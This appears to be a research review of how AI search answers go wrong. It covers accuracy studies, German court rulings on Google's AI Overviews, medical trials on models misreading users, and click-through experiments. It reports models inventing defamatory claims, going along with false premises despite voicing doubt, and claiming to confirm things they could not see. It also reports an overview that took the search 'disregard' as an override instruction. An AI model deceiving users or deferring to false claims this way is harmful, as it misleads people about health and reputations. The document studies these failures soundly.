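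The study found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, and included false information attributed to a named outlet. Accuracy problems followed at 20 percent, including invented and outdated details. These shares overlap because an answer could have several problems. With minor problems included, the total rises to 81 percent. Some answers presented opinion or satire as fact.

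Gemini accounts for much of the 31 percent sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, while each of the other three assistants had them in fewer than 25 percent. If all four gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17 percent. The 31 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a user of any one assistant would have encountered these problems.

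The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories involving many people and on stories that depend on who claimed what. They did better on simple facts, such as Elon Musk's birthplace. An earlier BBC round, published in February 2025, found significant problems in 51 percent of answers to questions about BBC news. The comparable figure in the EBU study was 37 percent.

The graders knew the stories well, so they could tell when an answer left out a qualification. They also work for organisations that lose readers when an assistant summarises their reporting, which gave them some reason to be strict. Nobody graded a list of links for the same questions. Such a list can put last week's report above today's, though it cannot attribute an invented quotation to the BBC.

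In separate BBC research, people held the outlet cited in an AI summary at least partly responsible for errors in it, even though the outlet had not written the summary.

### The Munich judgment

German courts have long been lenient towards search engines over the links they list. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, held that a search engine need not check pages before listing them. It reasoned that nobody could make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to check would threaten their existence. The operator has to act only when someone points out a violation that is obvious at first sight. In 2013 the same court had treated autocomplete suggestions as Google's own product, but still required Google to act only once it knew of a possible violation.

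Google asked the Munich court to apply the rule for links to its AI Overview, arguing that it only displays other people's information automatically and that the links make this clear to users. Its lawyers said at the hearing that people know not to trust AI text blindly. Google added that the publishers' complaint had not shown any obvious violation, that real customers had made similar accusations, and that the disputed text no longer appeared.

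On 28 May 2026 the court ruled largely for the publishers. Its main reason was that no linked page connected the publishers with the other companies. It also relied on the form of the overview, which answered "Yes", organised the material in a way that none of the linked pages did, and added advice. The judges treated the statement as Google's own because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

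They gave two reasons for not giving AI Overviews the protection that link lists have. First, Google cannot easily check whether someone else's web page is true, but it can compare its own text with the pages linked below it. Second, links already make the internet usable without AI Overviews.

The judges accepted that users could check the links, but held that this does not excuse the statement. They drew on earlier cases about people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a headline that makes complete sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview also made complete sense on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court also said that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to open every link.

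The ruling is narrower than some headlines about it. The court did not decide whether Google has to check a statement only after someone complains. It did not need to, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form, and a search on 10 February, eight days after their first letter, still produced a similar text. However, the court refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations.

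The publishers lost on two points. The court refused to ban the overview's claim that they worked with a certain debt collector, because the judges did not consider it damaging in itself and the publishers had not shown that it was untrue. The court also refused to ban an accusation that readers might infer but that the overview did not contain. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the ban on the other claims. The judgment is an interim injunction, so it orders Google to stop and awards no damages.

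Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal. A company spokesperson told Xpert.Digital that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors", not the way AI Overviews work (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026). The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) noted that Google also repeated its argument that "people can dig deeper and verify", which the court had just rejected.

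### Other rulings and American law

Four days after the Munich judgment, a court in Berlin took the opposite view of the same product. A perfume company had objected that overviews and AI Mode answers named cheap imitations of its scents and linked to the sellers. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the claim. The court reasoned that a reasonably attentive user understands that Google has created a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write content of its own. It also held that Google does not steer the content of the answers, because that depends on what others have published.

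The law firm SKW Schwarz, in *KI Flash* (2026), considers the two decisions compatible. The Berlin case was about trade marks, and the court had to decide whether Google used the perfume names in its own commercial communication. The answers in that case also stayed close to the search results, with a link for each statement. These differences explain the different outcomes, but the courts still disagreed about control. The Munich court held that Google alone could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court held that Google had no decisive influence on what they produced.

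Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on liability. He cites rulings from Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg (on a chatbot's fabrication) and Hamm (under unfair competition law). This evidence is weaker than it looks because it omits Berlin, the surgeons in the Frankfurt case lost, and the Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, whose view would outweigh all of these.

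The doctor's case strengthens the Munich side. He wrote to Google the day he learned of the answer, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September also had no effect. On 24 September 2026, less than four weeks after the colleague's warning, the regional court in Aachen banned the statements. The court followed the Munich reasoning and extended it to AI Mode.

Such claimants face a further obstacle in the United States, where they must generally show at least negligence to win a defamation suit, whereas a German injunction does not require proof that the company was at fault. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT summarized a lawsuit for a journalist and invented an accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, a radio host. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It held that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the text as fact, partly because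 of ChatGPT's warnings about errors, and that Walters had not shown negligence. The Munich case also differed in its facts, because the overview had no such warning in its text.

For lists of links, American search engines can rely on Section 230, a federal statute that protects them from liability for content that others provide. It does not protect a company from liability for content the company helps to create. Whether it covers AI answers therefore depends on whether the company helped to create them, which is much the same question as in the German cases.

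### Is a generated answer the provider's own statement?

The argument that it is has several premises, and they do not hold equally well for every answer.

One reason to hold Google liable is that the answer contains something new. Google's defence that it only summarises others fails when the model merges two companies, because nobody else has made the claim. A newspaper that mixed up two court files could not defend itself by printing the file numbers. The defence is stronger for the customers' complaints, since reviewers apparently did make such accusations. The Munich court still held Google responsible, because the wording was new and Google had not shown that the accusations were true. But if new wording is enough to make a claim Google's own, almost any paraphrase would qualify, and the product works by paraphrasing. A fairer test would be whether the answer keeps the attribution.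 "Some customers report that the company ignores letters" summarises reviews, but removing "some customers report that" turns it into a claim about the company.

The premise about control is weak on its own. Google chooses the model, its instructions and the search system behind it, but nobody at Google writes or reads a particular overview before it appears, so both courts are partly right. Google also controls the formula that ranks its links, yet German courts have not treated the ranking as a statement about the pages. Control makes Google responsible for a claim only if the answer contains one, so liability still depends on what the answer says.

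Both courts considered how a reasonable user would understand the answer, but neither cited a survey of actual users. They may both have been right about the text they were judging, because "Yes" in reply to a question about a scam states a conclusion, while a list of perfume sellers with links reads like a search result.

Once someone has complained, it is hard to dispute that Google could have checked its answer. The Aachen court remarked that Google's own AI would have found the statements false if Google had given it the doctor's objections. The premise is weaker before any complaint. Comparing an answer with the pages it cites could catch merged identities and the roughly one claim in nine that Xu and colleagues found inconsistent with its sources. It could not catch a hoax, because the answer would match the page. This favours the rule that the Munich court considered but left open,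 that the duty to check begins with a complaint.

The Munich judges also made the practical argument that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, a company that an overview had confused with another might have nobody to sue, because the claim did not appear on the linked pages. This is a strong reason to hold Google responsible for merged claims, but a weaker one for faithful summaries, since the victim can still sue whoever wrote the page.

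The judges gave Google's freedom of expression little weight because the overview came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. Google could fairly object that the court had treated the same text as Google's own statement when assigning blame. The two positions are consistent only if liability comes from publishing a harmful text, whether or not it expresses anyone's belief. A company that prints a directory with a false entry is in that position, since nobody would call the entry its opinion.

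## Answers that misread the user's question or circumstances

A situational misreading is an answer that assumes the wrong intention, premise or circumstances for the person asking. Such an answer can still be true, match the pages it cites and concern the right person or company. Most accuracy tests miss these errors because they compare the answer with an answer key or a web page, and neither contains anything about the user.

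Misreadings fall into four kinds, depending on what the system assumed:

- Wrong intention: the user wanted one thing and the system supplied another, such as a reply to a phrase that the user was only looking up.
- False premise accepted: the question contains a mistaken assumption, and the answer builds on it instead of correcting it.
- Wrong population: the answer holds for most people, or for people of another country, sex or age, but not for this user.
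- Unknown state treated as known: the right answer depends on something the system cannot observe, such as whether a dressing covers a wound, and the system replies as if it had looked.

### Who matches the answer to the person

Suppose a hundred people type the same short query, and 60 of them mean one thing by it, 30 another and 10 a third. A paragraph written for the most common meaning answers only the 60. A page of results with a link for each meaning can help all hundred if they recognise the link that applies to them. Some won't, and a ranking by popularity may push the rarest meaning off the page. But a list lets people see that the query has several meanings and choose between them, which a paragraph about one meaning doesn't.

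In January 2026 The Guardian reported on AI Overviews that gave the normal range for liver blood tests. According to Gizmodo, the newspaper complained that they offered "masses of numbers, little context" and took no account of nationality, sex or ethnicity. As a hypothetical example, if the upper limit for a liver enzyme were 40 units in men and 30 in women, an overview that gave 40 would be correct for men but would lead a woman with a result of 35 to think it was normal. The cited page may well contain the figure of 40, so a reader would find the mistake only by checking whether the answer applied to her.

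The system's error was to assume the user's sex without telling her, when the range depends on it. She hadn't mentioned her sex, but the system could still have given both ranges, said which sex its range applied to, asked her, or pointed her to the range printed on her own laboratory report.

The liver overviews may also have contained plain errors. Pamela Healy, chief executive of the British Liver Trust, which had raised the problem, said in a statement that the figures could "vary drastically" from what is considered normal (British Liver Trust, 2026). Many people with liver disease have no symptoms until a late stage, and she feared that some would mistake a bad result for a good one and skip their follow-up appointment.

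Google removed the overviews for the two queries The Guardian had named, and Gizmodo found that users then saw short extracts from ordinary results. An extract can also give a single range for everyone, though the full page may explain who it applies to. The charity now called Liver UK warned that a differently worded question might still produce a misleading overview. In November, it joined other health charities in asking the British government for safety standards for AI-generated health information (Liver UK, 2026).

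### Search phrases treated as conversation

On 22 May 2026, when people searched Google for "disregard", its AI Overview treated the word as an instruction. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reports that the overview replied that it would ignore the previous prompt and start fresh. Searches for "ignore", "forget" and "remember" had similar problems, and adding the word "definition" didn't help. Google acknowledged that the feature was "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and promised a fix. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) notes that the dictionary entry was still on the page, but below the overview and a large blank space.

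In June a Reddit user searched for "you mean a lot to me", expecting an explanation of the phrase, and Google's AI Overview replied that the feeling was mutual. Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, repeated the search with similar results. Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude answered more formally when given the same words in a chat window.

Words typed into a search box are usually something to look up, while the same words in a chat window are a message. Now that Google is merging search with conversation, where the user types is a less reliable guide to what they intend. Mistaking a search for a message does little harm, because everyone notices the error and can scroll down. The liver ranges were more dangerous because they looked exactly like the answer people wanted.

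### Questions that contain a false premise

In 2022 Google described a search for "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln". The featured snippet gave an accurate date for Lincoln's assassination, but as an answer to that question it implied that Snoopy was the killer. Google trained its systems to detect false premises better, and reported that snippets now appeared 40 percent less often for such queries. It withheld the snippet and left the list of results, without trying to correct the user.

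A language model can go further than a snippet by making up support for a premise that has none. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw* (2025) describes users inventing proverbs and asking Google what they meant. According to the AI Overview, "You can't lick a badger twice" meant that you can't trick someone twice. The same page reported no results for the exact phrase, a sign that the proverb wasn't real, but the overview explained it as if it were. Google replied that its systems look for the most relevant results even for nonsensical searches, and that it had limited overviews where the web has little on a subject.

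*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge that people might really believe, and turned each into five queries of increasing conviction. The first asks whether the claim is true. The second suggests that it is, and the third refers to evidence for it. The fourth asks for a report supporting the claim, and the fifth demands one with citations.

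Models that reason step by step before answering were 2 to 11 percentage points more accurate than the same models without reasoning. They still failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims, averaged over the five levels of insistence, and 37 to 70 percent at the most insistent level. Reasoning also made the models more decisive, which made them less accurate on claims that are partly true. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 18.5 percent of those claims correctly without reasoning and 5.0 percent with it.

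The averages overstate how often a model gives in to a user. About four-fifths of the claims come from a game in which players tried to write statements that would fool others, so a model may fail to object because it doesn't know the facts. The two strongest levels are writing assignments, and some people who ask for a one-sided article know it is one-sided. The rise from one level to the next is better evidence of deference, because only the wording changes while the claims stay the same. In 57 percent of the 240 failures the researchers read closely, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning before supporting the false claim.

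Hu and colleagues found no sign of such deference in AI Overviews on baby care, but their questions were near the mild end of this scale. The newer test used models from 2025. Later models have more knowledge, so today's rates are probably lower.

*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studies false premises in real patients' questions. The questions came from 33,090 exchanges on a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer medical questions. GPT-5 compared the question each patient asked with the one the clinician in effect answered, and flagged cases where the clinician had corrected an assumption and addressed a different question. This left 1,103 questions, about 3 percent. In one example, a person who has found a small bump under an armpit asks for the best treatments for lymphoma, and the clinician explains that lymphoma is rare and the bump is probably harmless.

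The researchers then gave patients' questions to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and judged separately whether each reply corrected the assumption in the question and whether it still answered the original question. Models often did both. For example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin had stubbed her toe, which had turned red, and asked how to take out a splinter. GPT-5 warned her that diabetic feet can become infected quickly and that she should not remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, but then explained how to remove it.

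That reply fails the physicians' standard because she needs someone to examine her foot the same day, and the instructions make it easier not to go. The standard is strict, since a reply would also fail if it put the warning first and gave instructions only for people who cannot reach a doctor. It seems right in this case, though, because she had already told the model that her toe was red. That fact should have decided the answer, but the model treated redness as a condition for her to check.

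Challenging more premises can also introduce errors. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that checking a question's assumptions poorly makes a model worse at answering questions in general. This is partly because false premises are rare. If 33 questions in a thousand contain one, as on the Reddit forum, a checker that catches 80 percent of them will object correctly about 26 times. If it also objects wrongly to 5 percent of the sound questions, it will make about 48 needless corrections, nearly two for every useful one.

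### What an assistant cannot see

An assistant can have all the relevant medical guidance and still lack the fact that the answer depends on. Bali, Arakawa and colleagues studied this in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) with 73 people having surgery for skin cancer. While they waited for surgeons to close their wounds, the patients practised a 14-step dressing procedure on a mock facial wound, using the supplies they would later use at home. They wore a smartwatch and could ask questions aloud. A researcher controlled the voice that replied, so the questions were natural, but no language model was answering yet.

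Fifty-seven of the patients asked 171 questions. Half were about how to carry out a step, and 36 were about identifying an object, such as "Is this the tape?" The patients resolved 11 questions themselves. Answering 67 of the other 160 (41.9 percent) required facts that the procedure could not supply. Forty-five depended on the physical state of something, such as the wound or the dressing, 21 on the surroundings, and 5 on what the patient had already done. Some questions fit more than one group.

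Two researchers, one of them a medical professional, wrote a reference reply to each question using only the text that a model would have. They could not see the tape either, so they described it to let the patient check, rather than confirming or refusing. When a patient asked whether a piece of dressing was the right size, they replied that it should cover the wound completely. They gave identifying descriptions in 36 cases, a criterion or condition for the patient to apply in 5, and a clarifying question in 4. An ordinary page of instructions similarly describes what the tape looks like and leaves the reader to compare.

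The team then gave the same questions to seven language models as text. In the first round, the models received the conversation so far. The second round added the full procedure, and the third added a four-page handout on care after surgery. The average share of replies with at least one error fell from 68 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the second and 55 percent in the third. Even with all the material, the best model made errors in 39 percent of its replies.

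Not all of those errors are situational misreadings. Incorrect medical or procedural advice was the most common fault for six of the seven models, even with the handout. In roughly a third of the errors, the model treated something unseen as known or moved on to a later step too soon. For example, when a patient held up a packet and asked whether it was Vaseline, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed that it was and told the patient to open it. The researchers' rules count this as an error even if the packet did contain Vaseline, because the model couldn't have verified it.

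Adding the procedure, which listed the steps but didn't show which one the patient was on, also created errors. Six of the seven models more often introduced a later step before the patient had finished the current one. When a patient who was washing their hands asked "Do I do it?", GPT-4o's reply without the procedure was about hand washing. With the procedure, it also told them to put the bag of supplies on the counter.

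Across the seven models, 35 replies newly skipped ahead to a later step and 7 no longer did. The net increase was 28 among 1,197 pairs of replies, or a little over 2 percentage points, so the side effect was much smaller than the benefit. Many of these replies would have done little harm, because a patient can usually remember to finish washing before picking up a bag. The result matters more as evidence of how the errors arise. Knowledge of the usual course of events led the models to answer as if this patient were following it.

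Explicit instructions helped but did not solve the problem. Bali and colleagues repeated the test with six models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They told the models not to infer anything they could not observe, to offer a description, a criterion or a question instead, and not to move on early. The error rate averaged 47.5 percent over all three rounds and ranged from 36.3 to 59.1 percent across models. The lowest rate for any combination of model and material was 28.1 percent. The 47.5 percent average is not comparable with the earlier 55 percent because it includes rounds with less material and a partly different set of models. Claude Haiku 4.5 again confirmed the Vaseline that it could not see.

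GPT-4o graded the replies. Its judgment of whether a reply contained an error matched the human reviewers' consensus about 84 percent of the time, so differences of a few points between models mean little. The drop from 68 to 55 percent is more reliable because every model improved. The patients came from one clinic and were mostly in their seventies, and the mock wounds did not bleed or hurt. An assistant with a camera could have identified the tape, though it would sometimes misjudge what it saw.

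### The Oxford trial

Unlike the patients in the wound-care study, who knew what they were looking at, people with new symptoms often don't know which of them matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much this affects the help they get. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants had to choose a course of action on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

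The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. Separately, the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios and had GPT-4o play the patient in simulated conversations.

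| | At least one relevant condition | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participants with the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used chatbots. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action, which is the decision that matters most.

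The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of the conversations, or about 69 percent on average, compared with 95 percent when they had the whole scenario. Misreading by the models can explain this drop of about 26 percentage points, but not the larger drop that followed. At least another 34 points were lost because participants left the condition out of their final answer even though it had appeared on their screen.

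Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's opening message contained only part of the information needed. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some participants narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" Others supplied a detail that misled the model. In one conversation, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case.

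Some of the models' mistakes were simpler misreadings. In one conversation, a model recommended both a partial American phone number and Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, to a person in Britain. In two other conversations, participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

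On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. The conditions that participants finally listed were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7 percent. The scoring probably favours the models, because an answer needed only one relevant condition to count as correct and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. That could explain part of a 60-point gap, but hardly all of it.

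The trial used models from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Better medical knowledge alone would not close the gap, since the old models already identified a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when they had the facts. Newer models might be better at drawing those facts out, but the trial did not test them. Its participants were also acting out someone else's illness from a written description. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to do so.

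### Asking before answering

Doctors have long dealt with partial accounts by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and what a model needs to know to help. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors reached the accepted diagnosis in 66 cases after reading the referral letter and taking a history. Most medical tests of language models skip history-taking by supplying a complete case.

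Models tend to answer too early when a test includes cases where they should ask for more information first. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models patients' accounts as they unfolded over several turns, and checked whether each reply recommended the right next action at that moment. Instructions improved 10 of the 11 models. But when the right action was to ask for more information, only 33.5 percent of the instructed models' replies did so. The other replies often failed because the model had already recommended some form of care.

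*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes such failures to training, in which a model learns to continue the text it is given but not to detect missing information. This plausibly explains the default behaviour, but the limit isn't fixed, because developers can train a model to request missing details.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google with 163 people in the United States, who brought their own health questions. In the first study, ten people tried one assistant that answered immediately and another instructed to ask at least four questions before answering. Eight preferred the second. One said it was more like talking to a doctor, and that it gave them confidence that the assistant "wants to know more before jumping right into an answer".

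In the second study, with 11 people, the assistant now answered and asked questions in the same reply, but only one participant in ten directly answered its questions. The rest hadn't noticed them in the long text or thought they were rhetorical. For the third study, the researchers consistently put the questions at the end and tried moving the answer into a separate column. Of the 12 participants, 6 preferred two columns and 4 preferred one.

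The last study compared the finished version, Wayfinding AI, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model Google developed it from. Each of 130 people used both for at least three minutes, in random order and without being told which was which. Wayfinding AI asked a specific clarifying question in 87.7 percent of its first replies, compared with 8.0 percent for Gemini. Participants rated each assistant separately and were more satisfied with Wayfinding AI's helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, its tailoring to their situation, its understanding of their goals and its efficiency.

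In a direct comparison, participants again preferred Wayfinding AI on the first four of these measures. They were neutral about efficiency, ease of use, and which assistant they would choose for a future question, so they may find an assistant more attentive and still not want the extra turns every time. The benefit also seems to depend on the question, since someone who asks what a vaccine protects against has few details to add. Conversations about the cause of a symptom lasted 5.0 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with Gemini, while the difference was not significant for other subjects.

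The ratings measure what people thought of the answers. Nobody checked whether the answers were more accurate or suited the person better than answers given without asking questions first. A question such as "Have you had any recent infections?" makes a reply seem tailored even if the model would have given the same reply without it. The two assistants also had different layouts, so participants could tell them apart, and the researchers cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of the second column.

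Asking is also not always the best way to handle a missing fact. The experts in the wound-care study asked a question in only 4 of 171 cases, because a description of the tape let the patient work out the missing fact without another turn. A description works when users can recognise what they need to check. A patient with a headache may not know that its sudden onset is important, and then the assistant has to ask. Developers have written rules about when a model should ask, but CARE-Bench suggests that instructions alone only partly solve the problem.

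### Memory as a cure and a cause

An assistant that remembers its users could skip some of the questions. According to Mehta, Google promised a version of Search with highly personalised responses at its 2026 developer conference. A stored profile might contain a person's age, sex, country and long-term illnesses, which the liver overviews did not account for. It could also have prevented the advice to someone in Britain to call an Australian emergency number.

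A profile would help much less when the missing fact is new, such as what the patient is holding or whether the dressing covers the wound. Each scenario in the Oxford trial described the patient's present symptoms, way of life and medical history. A profile could supply most of the last two, but the participant would still have to report the symptoms. Personalisation should therefore reduce errors about populations more than errors about a person's current state.

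Bean et al. and Bali et al. both found that more context can mislead a model. In the wound-care study, giving models the full procedure reduced errors overall but made them more likely to assume that the patient had moved on. In two of the 30 conversations from the Oxford trial, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. Neither study gave a model a stored profile, so the results bear on memory only by analogy, but an old trip in a user's chat history could distract a model much as "Saudi Arabia" did.

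True context can also mislead an assistant. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes Ramaswamy and colleagues' evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. When the account of the symptoms included friends or relatives playing them down, the recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds of a shift were 11.7 times as high, but the size of the effect is very uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). An assistant with memory would carry a relative's remark, such as "you always worry too much", into the next conversation.

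People also search on behalf of others. One participant in the studies by Sayres and colleagues, a 33-year-old woman, wanted to ask about her child's fussiness as well as her own fertility. If a fifth of her health searches were about someone else, a system that always applied her profile would improve on general answers for 80 percent of her searches but tailor the rest to the wrong patient. For example, its answer about paracetamol would leave out the child's dose, which a general answer might have included.

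A wrong assumption about the user does less harm when the answer states it. A mother asking about her child's dose can see at once that an answer beginning "For a woman of 33, the usual dose is" does not apply to her child. If the system uses her profile to select the adult dose without saying so, the answer looks like general advice.

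## Whether users notice and check errors

A wrong answer misleads only people who don't notice the error, so a system's error profile includes how easily users can detect its mistakes.

### Disagreement that users can see

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, point out that a page of links lets people see whether several sources agree and judge a page partly by who published it. A single fluent answer can hide a disagreement. For example, Google's answer gave one opening year for the Bob Marley museum, although a page it cited gave two.

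The list helps only where the pages differ, since pages that all repeat the same mistake seem to confirm it.

Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. A remedy for overreliance can easily cause underreliance. Suppose a system is right 90 times in 100, and a warning leads users to reject a fifth of its answers at random. They avoid 2 wrong answers but lose 18 right ones. To be useful, a warning has to make people reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

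In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on whether users notice and check AI errors, and distinguished three things that researchers often conflate. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may need checking, verification is checking it against another source, and reliance is letting it affect a decision. People can be skeptical without checking, or check and still miss the error. Nearly all the experiments measured reliance, but few measured skepticism directly, so it is often unclear why a remedy worked or failed.

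### Clicks with and without AI Overviews

The best evidence on how people use AI Overviews in daily life comes from a randomised experiment. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop, and recorded their browsing for two weeks in January and February 2026. A browser extension left Google unchanged for 396 people, and for another 374 it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. The remaining 295 were sent to AI Mode whenever they searched. In each of the first two groups, more than 95 percent noticed no change or weren't sure.

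The researchers posted a draft in April and revised it in June. PPC Land gives the revised figures, which differ little from the first ones. Organic clicks are clicks on links that aren't ads. The last four rows cover only searches for which Google produced an overview.

| | April draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Searches observed | 70,132 | 68,089 |
| Searches that triggered an overview | about 42% | about 41% |
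| Organic clicks per search, overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Organic clicks per search, overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Reduction in organic clicks | 38% | 39.8% |
| Increase in searches with no organic click | 33% | 34.5% |

Searches that triggered no overview produced about the same number of clicks in both groups, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the very top of the page. But Google decides where each overview goes, so searches with an overview there may also differ in other ways.

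The June revision added two analyses promised in the April draft. In the first, people who clicked on a result stayed on the page about as long, and returned to the results or left within ten seconds about as often, whether or not Google had shown them overviews. This counts against Google's claim that overviews bring websites "higher-quality clicks". The second analysis split searches by purpose and found a large effect for information searches, which made up 71 percent of the total. For searches aimed at reaching a particular site or buying something, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero, although they had fewer of those searches.

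At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and how easily they found things. The two groups gave nearly the same ratings, about 4 out of 5. This is good evidence that people did not miss the overviews, but the ratings are a coarse measure of the overviews' value. The survey asked about Google as a whole, overviews appeared in only two out of five searches, and saving a few seconds on each would hardly change anyone's rating.

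People in the AI Mode group noticed a difference and were 1.14 points less satisfied overall than people with ordinary Google. They also clicked links to outside sites less often (0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53). Many of them left the study or found ways around the extension, so this comparison is not a fair test. Those who disliked AI Mode most were probably the most likely to leave, which would make the true drop in satisfaction larger. People in this group also hadn't chosen AI Mode, unlike most people who use it.

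An observational study also found that people clicked search results less often when the page had an AI overview. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults on a Pew Research Center panel in March 2025. Participants clicked a search result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26 percent of visits to pages with an overview and 16 percent of visits to pages without one. Only about 1 percent of visits to pages with an overview led to a click on a source it cited.

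This study compares different searches, and Google may show overviews for questions that need fewer clicks anyway. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for query length and form and for each person's habits, but the searches may differ in other ways. The randomised experiment doesn't have this problem, so the case that overviews reduce clicks no longer depends on the panel.

The panel's figure of 1 percent is probably a little low, because the researchers counted clicks on at most three cited sources per overview and collected the results pages in April, after the searches, when Google may have been citing different sites. In Agarwal and Sen's data, links inside overviews received about 8 percent of all clicks. If that refers to searches with an overview, that is about 3 clicks per hundred searches (0.37 × 0.08). On either figure, very few people open the pages that would let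 them check what they have read.

### What a missing click means

Agarwal and Sen write in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* that people who did not click through "were content with the answers on Google's own page". The experiment does not establish this, because it recorded where people went but not whether the overviews were right or whether people believed them.

In the June figures, 73 of every hundred searches with an overview ended without an organic click, compared with 54 when the extension hid the overview, so the overview prevented a click in about 19 of every hundred searches. If one overview in ten is wrong and these 19 searches are typical, about 17 of the users got a correct answer without having to visit a site, and about 2 got a wrong one. Both groups look the same in the data, and they may have been equally satisfied. Someone who found the overview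 useless and gave up would also look the same.

People click links to read more or to book a hotel they have just read about, as well as to check an answer, so a click does not show that someone checked. Those who do check may find the same mistake on the linked page. Click counts therefore measure publishers' losses much better than harm to users, and developers who once treated a click as a sign of success need another measure. To measure harm, researchers need questions with known answers and a system whose mistakes they can identify.

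### Faster decisions and an error that nobody caught

Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran the first experiment of this kind, published in 2025 as *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. Ninety people imagined running a delivery service and made five choices, each between two cars. The better car had more cargo space relative to its length, with the rear seats folded down. Some participants used a search engine that returned links, and the rest used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that replied in prose.

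The researchers chose the fifth pair of cars because the model tended to get it wrong. For the Toyota 4Runner, a large car, the model often gave the cargo space with the seats up.

| | Links | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per decision | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct choices, first four pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct choices, fifth pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

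On the first four pairs, where the model was right, written answers halved the time taken, and the small difference in accuracy could easily be chance. Written answers also halved accuracy on the fifth pair, where the model was wrong.

None of the 51 people with the prose tool caught its mistake, so the figure of 47 percent overstates how alert they were. The 24 who chose correctly did so because their wording had produced a correct answer. The other 27 received a wrong answer and followed it. Nobody who saw the wrong cargo space asked about it again, even though the number was strangely small for such a big car. People with the prose tool rated it as reliable as the other group rated theirs.

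The researchers chose a question that the model would get wrong, so the experiment shows what happens after an error but not how often errors occur. Together, the two results give a rough idea of when written answers are worth having. If the 3-point difference on the ordinary pairs is real, the prose tool leads to better decisions overall as long as questions like the fifth make up fewer than about 6 in 100. If the difference is due to chance, the tool's only advantage is speed, and any question like the fifth makes decisions worse overall.

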